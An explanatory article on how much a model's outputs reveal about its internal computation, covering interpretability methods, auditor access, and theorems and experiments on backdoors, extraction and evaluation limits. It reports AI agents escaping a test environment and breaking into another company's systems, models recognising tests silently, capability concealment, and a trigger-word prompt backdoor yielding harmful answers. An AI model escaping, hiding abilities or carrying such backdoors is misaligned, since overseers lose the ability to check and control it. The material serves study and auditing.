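# What a model's outputs reveal about its internal computation: small networks and frontier systems compared

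## What can be inspected, and what the claim says

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to reach an answer. Most people judge a network by its answers, and interpretability, the study of what happens between input and output, exists partly because this can mislead them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently, with one using features of the problem that hold up elsewhere and the other using a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

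A stronger view is that an observer can learn nothing from a model's outputs about the computation that produced a decision. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an output and on what there is to learn about inside the network.

### From input to output

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses as an example a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by its own weight, a number that training fixed, and replaces a negative result with zero. If the input is 2 and the weights are 1, −1, 0.5 and 3, the products are 2, −2, 1 and 6, so the layer produces 2, 0, 1 and 6. These are activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. A different input would produce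 different activations from the same weights. Each unit in the second layer multiplies all four activations by four weights of its own, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output unit multiplies the second layer's activations by its own weights and adds the products. The network has 24 weights, not counting the constants that most networks also add at each unit.

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude put the same ingredients into a larger arrangement, the transformer. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention step moves information between positions: it scores how relevant each earlier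 position is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions, and adds in a mixture of what those positions hold. Its second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a much wider cousin of the pencil network and works on each position separately. If h is the residual stream and k the number of the layer, Barez and colleagues' equations for one layer read:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

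Every attention and MLP step adds to the stream, so the stream's final state is the sum of the starting vectors and those steps' contributions. (The equations omit a rescaling operation called layer normalisation.) A researcher can therefore examine what each component contributed, which makes transformers easier to analyse than their size suggests.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table of weights to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each run is called a forward pass. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is output that a person can read and also input to every later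 pass.

### How much can happen between readable steps

Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and processes it in the next pass. A transformer can therefore do many computations in parallel in one pass, but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit as opaque serial depth. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. The depth is the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. In the pencil network, the first layer takes two steps (multiply, then replace negatives). The second takes four, because adding four numbers in pairs needs two rounds, and the output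 takes three, for a total of nine. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the researchers calculate at most 4,490 steps in the smallest version they treat and 11,662 in the largest, with tokens as the readable points and the longest permitted text. These are upper bounds because finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, and the researchers instead measure one that is known to work.

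Architecture affects depth more than scale does. In a transformer with L layers, vectors of width D and a text of T tokens, depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so doubling the length of the text adds little. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next, has a depth proportional to (L + T) log D, so a long text makes it deep. Some experimental language models feed their hidden state back in place of a written token. If nobody can read that state, the total depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of such steps.

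*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for what counts as readable that an outsider could apply before training starts. Roughly, a step counts if it produces text tokens whose meanings the model first acquired by learning to imitate human-made material. The rule is deliberately permissive, so a chain of thought that later training has made illegible still counts. Opaque serial depth bounds how much unwritten serial reasoning a model could do between tokens, but doesn't measure how much it does. The researchers' organisation, Redwood Research, gives a fuller account of the measure and finds no depth above 17,000 steps among open models with a written chain of thought.

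At least some of the largest systems can do only limited reasoning without writing it out. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, concludes that the most capable model of each company it assessed could not do long serial reasoning without its chain of thought. This limit may not last. Redwood Research notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's newer Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and thinks a deeper architecture could be part of the cause, though the public evidence does not settle it.

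A model can also need the written text without following its content. Extra tokens give the model extra passes, whatever the tokens are, and researchers have tested this with filler such as rows of dots. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) therefore separates the meaning of the written trace, the path of the hidden states and the amount of serial computation, and objects that most experiments change more than one of these at a time.

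### Fixed arithmetic in both cases

A language model's forward pass is deterministic, like a small network's. The same weights and input give the same activations and logits. A chatbot may still answer the same question differently on two occasions, mostly because each token is then drawn at random, and an operator can switch that off by always taking the token with the highest score. So a small network's determinism does not make it easier to inspect than a chatbot.

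Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum of thousands of terms can come out slightly differently when the hardware adds them in another order. This occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts from two otherwise identical runs then diverge. The rounding does not add a different kind of process to the model.

The two cases differ in size, training and how much of the calculation a person can follow. Anyone can copy out 24 weights, but reading aloud the 27 billion weights of the largest Gemma 3 model, at one a second, would take more than 850 years. Researchers also tend to train small networks on a single task with a known solution, such as addition, so they can compare the network's internals with that solution. A language model learns from all kinds of text and then receives further training, and most of what it does has no textbook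 algorithm. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it produced one token. Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace.

### Who can see what

An observer may have any of five levels of access to a language model. The table lists them from shallowest to deepest and shows who usually has each level for a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release).

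| Level | What the observer sees | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The text returned | Users, outside auditors, developer |
| Written reasoning | The chain of thought, in full or as a summary | Developer; some outside auditors; users in part |
| Logits | Scores or probabilities for possible next tokens | Developer; others where the interface offers them |
| Activations | The vectors computed in each pass | Developer; occasionally an invited auditor |
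| Weights | The trained numbers themselves | Developer |

Output-level inspection uses the first three levels, and internal inspection uses activations and weights. Anyone with the weights and the input can recompute everything above them in the table, except the random choices made in sampling. Anyone with the hardware can do this for an open-weight model, which is why much of the published research on internals uses open models.

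The literature more often uses the terms black-, grey- and white-box access, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use it for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations or token probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys someone else's model, with no view of the internals. There is less disagreement about who has what access. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to queries and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, and often give them days rather than weeks. They also warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, which helps to explain why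 companies hesitate to share them.

Some auditors have recently gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and the raw chains of thought. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. In November OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside assessors. According to the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) where an assessment needs them, and one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme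 as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Access can also be very limited when it matters most. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved, which is the most basic access, listed in the top row of the table.

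### Reading activations, and testing them

Researchers have to interpret the activations they record. The most common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record the residual stream while a model processes a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, train the probe on most of the recordings, and test it on the rest. If the probe can sort those, the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones.

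A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, which carries the starting vectors forward, so a fact about the opening words may remain decodable many layers later even if no later step depends on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also warns that activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit a coincidence in its training examples. The paper recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

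Activation patching is one such intervention. A researcher might run a model on the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", save an activation from the Poland run, and then repeat the France run with that activation pasted in at the same place. If the answer changes from Paris to Warsaw, the output depended on something the activation carried. This is evidence of decision-relevant computation, meaning an internal calculation that would change the output if someone changed it.

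*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three assumptions behind patching: that the chosen components account for every causal route, that the patch does not activate an otherwise inactive circuit, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest. A patch that changes nothing is especially hard to interpret, because other components may have compensated for it.

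### Three claims of different strength

The strong, no-information claim is that a model's outputs give an observer no information about the computation behind a decision. One counterexample refutes it. The bar for a counterexample is low, because any fact about that computation counts if an observer can guess it better with the outputs than without them. For example, if a network correctly adds thousands of pairs of numbers that were absent from its training data, an observer can conclude from its answers and a description of the training data that it is not just retrieving memorised sums.

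The underdetermination claim is only that more than one internal computation can produce the same outputs. A single pair of systems that agree on every input but compute their answers differently supports the claim. Refuting it for a class of systems would require a proof that the outputs determine the computation, apart from trivial differences such as the order in which the units are numbered. The claim is compatible with outputs being very informative, since they may rule out nearly every candidate computation and still leave two.

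The shortfall claim is that outputs reveal less than internals do about a particular internal variable, such as whether a model registers that it is being tested. This can be measured, and an experiment that recovers the variable equally well from outputs refutes the claim only for that variable. In principle, an inequality from information theory guarantees that an observer with both internals and outputs can do at least as well as one with outputs alone. In practice, the result depends on the tools. Goyal and colleagues stress that the score an auditor achieves with given resources is only a lower bound on what those resources allow, since a better method might score higher. A measured gap may therefore be due to poor questioning of the model, and a poor probe of the internals could hide a real gap.

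### One answer or many

All three claims depend on what counts as "output". Suppose a model answers "no" when someone asks whether 91 is prime. It may have found the factors 7 and 13, recalled the fact, or guessed, and an observer can't tell which from that one word. The no-information claim is therefore nearly true of a single answer, although the observer can still rule out any computation that would have produced "yes".

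An observer who can choose further questions can learn much more. Asking about hundreds of obscure numbers distinguishes guessing from the other possibilities. Comparing results for numbers with large and small factors may reveal a method that checks only small divisors. Changing one detail of a prompt while keeping the others fixed shows whether the answer depends on that detail. This is a causal fact about the model's inputs, but not about its components. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat the number of queries as a resource separate from depth of access, and they vary it from 100 to 3,000 per model in their tests on language models.

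An observer can test a small network on every possible input if the set of inputs is limited. The observer then knows the complete function, and any remaining uncertainty about the computation exists because different computations can produce the same function. Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so any set of queries is a tiny sample, and conclusions about untested prompts depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way on them. Barez and colleagues conclude from this that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. The sample may also be unrepresentative in a way that more queries would not correct. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access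 because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

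## What outputs can and cannot determine in theory

### Two networks for one function

A very small example is enough to establish the underdetermination claim. The absolute value |x| is the number x without its sign. Two networks compute it in different ways with ReLU (rectified linear unit), the usual name for the operation that replaces a negative number with zero:

Network A: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

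Network B: |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x

Network A has two hidden units, one active for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and adds their activations. Network B has one hidden unit, doubles that unit's activation, and subtracts the input, which reaches the output through a direct connection.

| Input | A's hidden units | A's output | B's hidden unit | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 2·3 − 3 = 3 |
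| −3 | 0 and 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 | 2·0 − (−3) = 3 |

The networks agree on every other input too, because ReLU(−x) always equals ReLU(x) − x, and putting that into A's formula gives B's.

Suppose someone picks one of the two networks by tossing a fair coin and lets an observer query it. Because the odds are even, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which network it is. Both networks return |x| for every input x, so after a million queries the odds are still even and the uncertainty is still 1 bit. Looking inside the network, for instance to count its hidden units, would remove that uncertainty.

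Outputs therefore give no information about whether the box holds A or B, but they do answer other questions about the network inside. An observer who knows that it is a ReLU network can tell from a few outputs that its slope changes at zero, so at least one unit must switch on or off there.

### The data-processing inequality

The general rule behind the example is a standard result of information theory. Let H be the complete internal state of a system: for a neural network, its weights and all the activations it computes. Let V be any fact that H fixes, such as which of two methods the network uses, and let O be everything the observer receives in reply to queries. The mutual information I(V;O) is the average number of bits by which O reduces the observer's uncertainty about V. The data-processing inequality is then

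I(V;O) ≤ I(V;H).

The inequality holds because H fixes V. Knowing H therefore removes all uncertainty about V, so I(V;H) equals the initial uncertainty, and the outputs cannot remove more than that. The inequality also holds when H does not fix V completely, as with a fact about the training data, provided that V affects the outputs only through H. Turning H into outputs can lose information about V but cannot create any, even if the system makes random draws along the way.

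None of this depends on what the system is made of. H could be the voltages in a microprocessor or the state of every cell in a nervous system, but it must be the complete state. A neuroscientist who records a few hundred cells out of millions has only part of H, and the animal's behaviour may well be more informative than the recording. Similarly, a language model's outputs may well be more informative than a poor probe of its internal state.

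The inequality sets an upper limit on I(V;O) but does not force it to be zero. Suppose a third network, C, returns x unchanged, and all three networks are equally likely. The observer starts with log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. Given −3, C returns −3, while A and B both return 3. The query therefore identifies the network one time in three and otherwise leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the outputs supply about 0.92 bits on average, while the internals supply all 1.58. If the choice is only between A and C, the outputs always identify the network, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Outputs can therefore lack all, some or none of the information about V that the internals provide, and only measurement can show which is true of a real model.

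### A table of every conversation

The |x| networks differ in a way that few people would care about. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that systems with the same behaviour can differ in something as important as whether they think. He defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. His argument requires two systems that behave identically, and would have done so if questioned differently, even though only one is intelligent.

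The unintelligent machine has an enormous table of conversations. In a conversation of limited length, a person can type only finitely many things, and each has finitely many sensible replies, so programmers could in principle store every sensible conversation in advance. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints a stored continuation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy proposed such a table in 1956 as an objection to Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence.

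Block doesn't think every internal difference matters to intelligence. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do but have different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. That dispute is about what intelligence is. The claim that outputs underdetermine computation requires only that looking up a reply is a different computation from working one out.

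The table would be finite but far too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. If only one in 10³⁰⁰ of them made sense, 10¹⁷⁰ would remain, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An observer who knows that a system fits into a data centre and gets sensible answers to freely chosen questions can therefore conclude that it does not run on Block's table. Questioning can also expose simpler tricks. Block discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitates a psychiatrist, which has about two hundred lines, picks out words such as "father" and returns stock replies. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they tried to find out what it could do. The thought experiment therefore supports the underdetermination claim, but outputs can still reveal a lot about any machine that someone could build.

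### Backdoors that no efficient observer can find

Block's two systems never differ in behaviour, but other pairs of systems can differ on inputs that nobody is able to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on ordinary applicants, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. This kind of hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

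"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of result, black-box and white-box. In the black-box theorem, a dishonest supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an observer without the key, who can freely query both the original and the backdoored version, cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The white-box theorems cover two training procedures, one that uses random Fourier features (a simple classifier built on randomly chosen wave functions) and one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, and about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph, are hard. Cryptographers and complexity theorists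 widely accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

The black-box theorem comes close to the no-information claim on whether a classifier has a backdoor, since an efficient observer can do hardly better than guess. But the limit is on computing power. The two versions give different answers to backdoored inputs, so an observer with unlimited time would find the difference, whereas unlimited time would not help with the |x| networks. The theorem also concerns only one fact about a system that someone designed to conceal it. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a supplier who plants a backdoor by corrupting the training data would probably fail the white-box standard, because statistical defences against such corruption already exist.

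The white-box theorems also count against always preferring internals to outputs as evidence. For the models they cover, an efficient observer who reads every weight is no better at finding the backdoor than one who can only query the model.

### Supervisors who see only text

Three papers from 2026 apply arguments of this kind to language models. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) ask whether a supervisor who sees only a model's text can tell knowledge from plausible invention. Their example is a question about what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another there is no such researcher, and an honest model declines to answer. The model receives the same question in both worlds, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both. If honesty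 means giving the right reply with probability at least 1 − ε, the model must report the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. For any ε below 0.5 these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no model can be honest in both worlds.

This first theorem is about what the model has access to. Inspecting the model's internals would not get around it, because the same model given the same question has the same activations in both worlds. The second theorem is about the supervisor. If checking a particular invented answer takes more resources than the supervisor has in either world, the supervisor observes the same thing in both and gives the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to answer in one world and decline in the other. This conclusion follows only because the argument assumes identical observations. Mason and Anand checked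 their formal results by computer, but they say the substantive question is whether the definitions fit real systems.

The paper's own experiments suggest that the premise often fails. They covered models from four open families and scored each possible signal of fabrication on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer length alone scored 0.63, since invented answers tended to be wordier. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, because it was highest when the answers were invented. Stated confidence is therefore still informative, since an observer who treated high confidence as a sign of fabrication would score between 0.64 and 0.72. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.757, but the theorems do not apply to an observer who can see those probabilities. The paper proves that text cannot separate cases in which the text is the same, but it does not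 prove that text is uninformative.

One of its lemmas is closely related to the data-processing inequality. If a second automated judge receives only what the first one passes on, it cannot recover a distinction that the first one lost, and adding more judges to the chain doesn't help. This limit doesn't apply to a later judge that also receives the original answer.

### Test suites with a blind spot

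*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a deployed system to be the model together with its prompt, tools, document store and other software. It shows that for any finite set of tests, and any system that passes them, another system with at least one different component gets the same verdicts. For example, the second system could have an added instruction that takes effect only on a word that none of the tests contains.

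A second theorem bounds the number of samples an observer needs to tell the two systems apart. Let ε be the average difference between their output distributions on the test inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With N random samples, any test flags the altered system more often than the original by at most Nε, so if ε is zero, no number of samples is enough. If ε is 0.001, a hundred samples give an advantage of at most ten percentage points. Whenever ε is above zero, a number of samples proportional to (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) is enough to bring the error rate below δ, which means millions of samples for ε = 0.001 and an error rate of 5 per cent.

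The theorem also shows that enough samples will expose any change to a model unless the change leaves its outputs on the test inputs exactly as they were. Su and colleagues built a change that ordinary tests would miss by adding a malicious instruction, tied to a trigger word, to a model's prompt. The altered system's decisions matched the original's on every ordinary test, but 81 per cent of its answers to 58 questions containing the trigger were harmful. The ordinary tests missed the change because their questions did not contain the trigger.

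### Evaluation as a partition of inputs

Asking more questions does not remove every limit. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts by grouping inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart. These groups partition the set of all possible inputs.

In a simple example, an evaluator can tell only whether a number is odd or even. It sends a system a number from 1 to 4 and accepts an odd reply to an odd number or an even reply to an even one, so after sending 2 it would accept 2 or 4. A system that can tell all four numbers apart might answer every odd number with 1 and every even number with 2. The evaluator then cannot distinguish it from a system that can tell only odd from even. A system that can tell only small numbers (1 or 2) from large ones (3 or 4) has to give the same reply to 1 and to 2, so the evaluator will reject one of those replies.

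Mahran proves in general that a system can hide distinctions finer than the evaluator's, but cannot fake a distinction it lacks if the evaluator tests the right pair of inputs. A pass therefore puts a lower bound on what the system can distinguish, but no upper bound. Barez and colleagues traced a similar asymmetry to the impossibility of testing a language model on every input, but Mahran's holds even under exhaustive testing. It also follows that if a strong system copies a weaker one exactly, no evaluator can tell from its behaviour that it is holding back, however fine the evaluator's distinctions. A detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment would do worse than chance, because it would flag systems that are actually weak and miss a perfect concealer.

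The theoretical model makes the strong assumptions that systems carry no memory from one question to the next, and that a system concealing its ability knows how the evaluator groups inputs and can compute the disguised outputs. A real system may do this imperfectly. The limit also applies to internal inspection, because a probe that gives the same reading for two internal states cannot show that the system treats them alike.

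The theorem contradicts the claim that outputs reveal nothing about internal computation. If a system passes the full test, the evaluator knows that it distinguishes every pair of inputs the evaluator can distinguish. This is only a modest fact about the system's internals, because a machine that copies its input back would also pass.

### Recovering a network from its answers

The impossibility arguments apply when the outputs could come from a wide range of systems. If the observer can assume a narrower range, the outputs may determine nearly everything about the system. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves this for a large class of fully connected ReLU networks, in which each layer feeds only the next.

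Their method uses kinks in the network's output. As an input changes steadily, the output changes at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, and then the rate changes. The observer finds each kink by querying points along a line, then makes a few more queries around it to find the surface on which that unit switches. For a unit in the first layer, the surface is flat across the whole input space, and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias (the constant the unit adds) up to a scaling factor. For a deeper unit, the surface bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's surface, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two units. The observer recovers the network one layer at a time.

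Outputs can never determine the order of the units in a layer or the scale of each unit's weights. Reordering the units leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change affects the method the network uses. Some networks have further ambiguities. For instance, if a later unit is never active at the same time as an earlier one, the weight between them has no effect and queries cannot reveal it.

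The theorem does not cover the |x| networks. Both of A's units switch at exactly x = 0, so a search finds one kink instead of two, which puts A in the vanishingly small set of networks that the theorem excludes. B has a direct connection from input to output. Rolnick and Körding expect their algorithm to work on networks with such connections after slight modification. But if the weight of the direct connection is also unknown, the outputs don't determine a unit's sign, because ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x means that a change in that weight can compensate for reversing the sign.

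The number of queries an observer needs depends heavily on what each query returns. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists five grades of feedback, from the most likely label alone to the raw numerical output. Rolnick and Körding used the raw output, while *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used only labels to extract networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to sort small images of handwritten digits or clothing into ten classes. Because a label such as "7" or "sandal" does not change gradually with the input, the attack traces the boundary between two labels and looks for places where it bends.

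The method recovered every unit in all four networks except those that were never active or were active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. After scaling, the recovered weights were correct to about five decimal places. The method used about 5 billion queries for each four-layer network, which has some 13,500 weights and biases, and about 106 billion for each six-layer one. The copies gave the same label as the originals on between 98.5 and 100 per cent of random inputs. The rarely active units matter more than these percentages suggest, because they can still determine the answer on the few inputs that activate them. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that matching predictions do not identify a network's parameters.

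An observer who has recovered a copy of one of these networks from its outputs can inspect the copy's internals in any way. But researchers who all have a network's weights can still disagree about how to explain it.

Ito and colleagues assume that the observer knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network calculates with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that attacks of this type usually need 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and that they do not apply to the larger image models it studies, which use 16 bits. The method is even less suited to language models, because their inputs are tokens, which an observer cannot change by a tiny amount, and because they contain attention and other components that the method cannot handle.

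### A production model's width, and its name

Some internal facts about a language model are nevertheless easy to recover. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the width of commercial models, meaning the number of entries in the residual-stream vector. A final table of weights turns the last of these vectors into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Since the width is much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits cannot vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of 2, every set of three logits lies on the same plane through the origin, whatever the prompt. An observer who collects enough sets can identify the plane and infer that the width is 2.

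To measure a real model's width h, the observer collects more than h full sets of logits from random prompts and counts how many independent directions they span. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the count stops growing at almost exactly 2,048. Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits, so the researchers reconstructed them from the top few probabilities, using a setting that let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. For under $20, they recovered the whole final table of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

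Even this method recovers only W·G, where G is an unknown h × h table. Carlini and colleagues prove that no observer can get W itself from a transformer's logits, because a different W, with a compensating change earlier in the model, would produce the same logits. The attack shows that outputs reveal something about a model's internals, but knowing the width and final table tells us little about how the model arrived at a particular answer.

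Text alone can reveal which model produced it. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for one-word answers to simple requests, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a coin flip. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each favours different answers. By comparing how often each answer came up, Bruckner assigned models to the correct family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. Bruckner also used the method to check whether an endpoint served the model it advertised. It wrongly rejected genuine models and wrongly accepted other models at the same rate, which was 7.3 per cent, or 10.6 per cent with only about 120 answers per check. The full set of 326,047 answers cost less than $35.

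If the answers point to an open-weight model, the observer can download the weights and inspect them, so a few hundred words of output can lead to complete internal access. This works because the list of candidates is short. Bruckner argues that a provider who matched a model's answers on arbitrary prompts would in effect be running that model. That is a reasonable assumption in practice, but the |x| networks show that it does not hold in principle. The method identifies only the model, not the system around it. When Su and colleagues tried a similar fingerprint, it could not detect changes to the prompt, tools or other surrounding software, and two models of very different size gave identical answers to 37.5 per cent of the questions. For a closed model, a correct identification gives the observer a name and perhaps a family, but not the weights.

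## Small networks that have been read completely, and those that have not

A complete reading of a network explains its behaviour on all inputs of interest and includes the size of the explanation's error. A person can have every weight and still not know why the network's answers are right. Researchers have completely read only a few small networks, and they disagree about how strict the standard should be.

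### Finding the second-largest number

*AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC trained each one on a simple task that a language model does easily. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

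Such a network reads one number at a time and keeps a hidden state h, with one entry for each neuron. For a list of n numbers x₀, x₁ and so on, the equations are:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wₕ hₜ + Wᵢₙ xₜ)

logits = Wₒᵤₜ hₙ

Wᵢₙ holds the weights from the input to the neurons, Wₕ those from the neurons' old values to their new ones, and Wₒᵤₜ those from the neurons to the logits. Each position in the list has one logit, and the network's answer is the position with the highest logit. With d neurons and a list of n numbers, the network has d + d² + nd weights, or 10 when d and n are both 2.

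ARC wrote a version of this smallest network by hand. Its input weights are 1 and −1. The rows of Wₕ are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of Wₒᵤₜ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The table shows two lists run through it.

| Step | Input (2, 1) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | ReLU(2, −2) = (2, 0) | ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0) |
| Wₕ times that state | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Wᵢₙ times the second number | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
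| State after the second number | ReLU(−1, 1) = (0, 1) | ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0) |
| Logits | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. For (2, 1), the second logit is higher, matching the position of the 1, and for (1, 2), the first is higher. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), the same pair as in Network A for |x|. Together they preserve the size and sign of x₀. Algebra shows that the logits always equal (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁), so the network is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

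### An error rate worked out from ten weights

Training produced a similar but imperfect network. It gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong when both numbers come from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). ARC can derive this rate from the weights without testing the network.

The derivation starts by rescaling the neurons so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the network's function unchanged. All the other weights then have the same signs as in the handmade version. Let Δ be the second logit minus the first. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative whenever it is smaller. Since the network has no added constants, Δ takes the form

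Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. On a graph with x₀ and x₁ as its axes, the network has six regions, all of them wedges that meet at the origin, and each wedge has its own a₀ and a₁.

Four of the wedges don't cross the diagonal x₀ = x₁. In these, only one neuron is active at the end, and the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee a correct answer. The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, where both neurons are active and the network switches its answer along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of x₀ = x₁. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network gets a pair wrong when it falls between the lines, in one of two slivers on opposite sides of the origin. Together the slivers take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle's 2π.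 Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. An observer who had only outputs would need tens of thousands of trials to estimate the rate as accurately.

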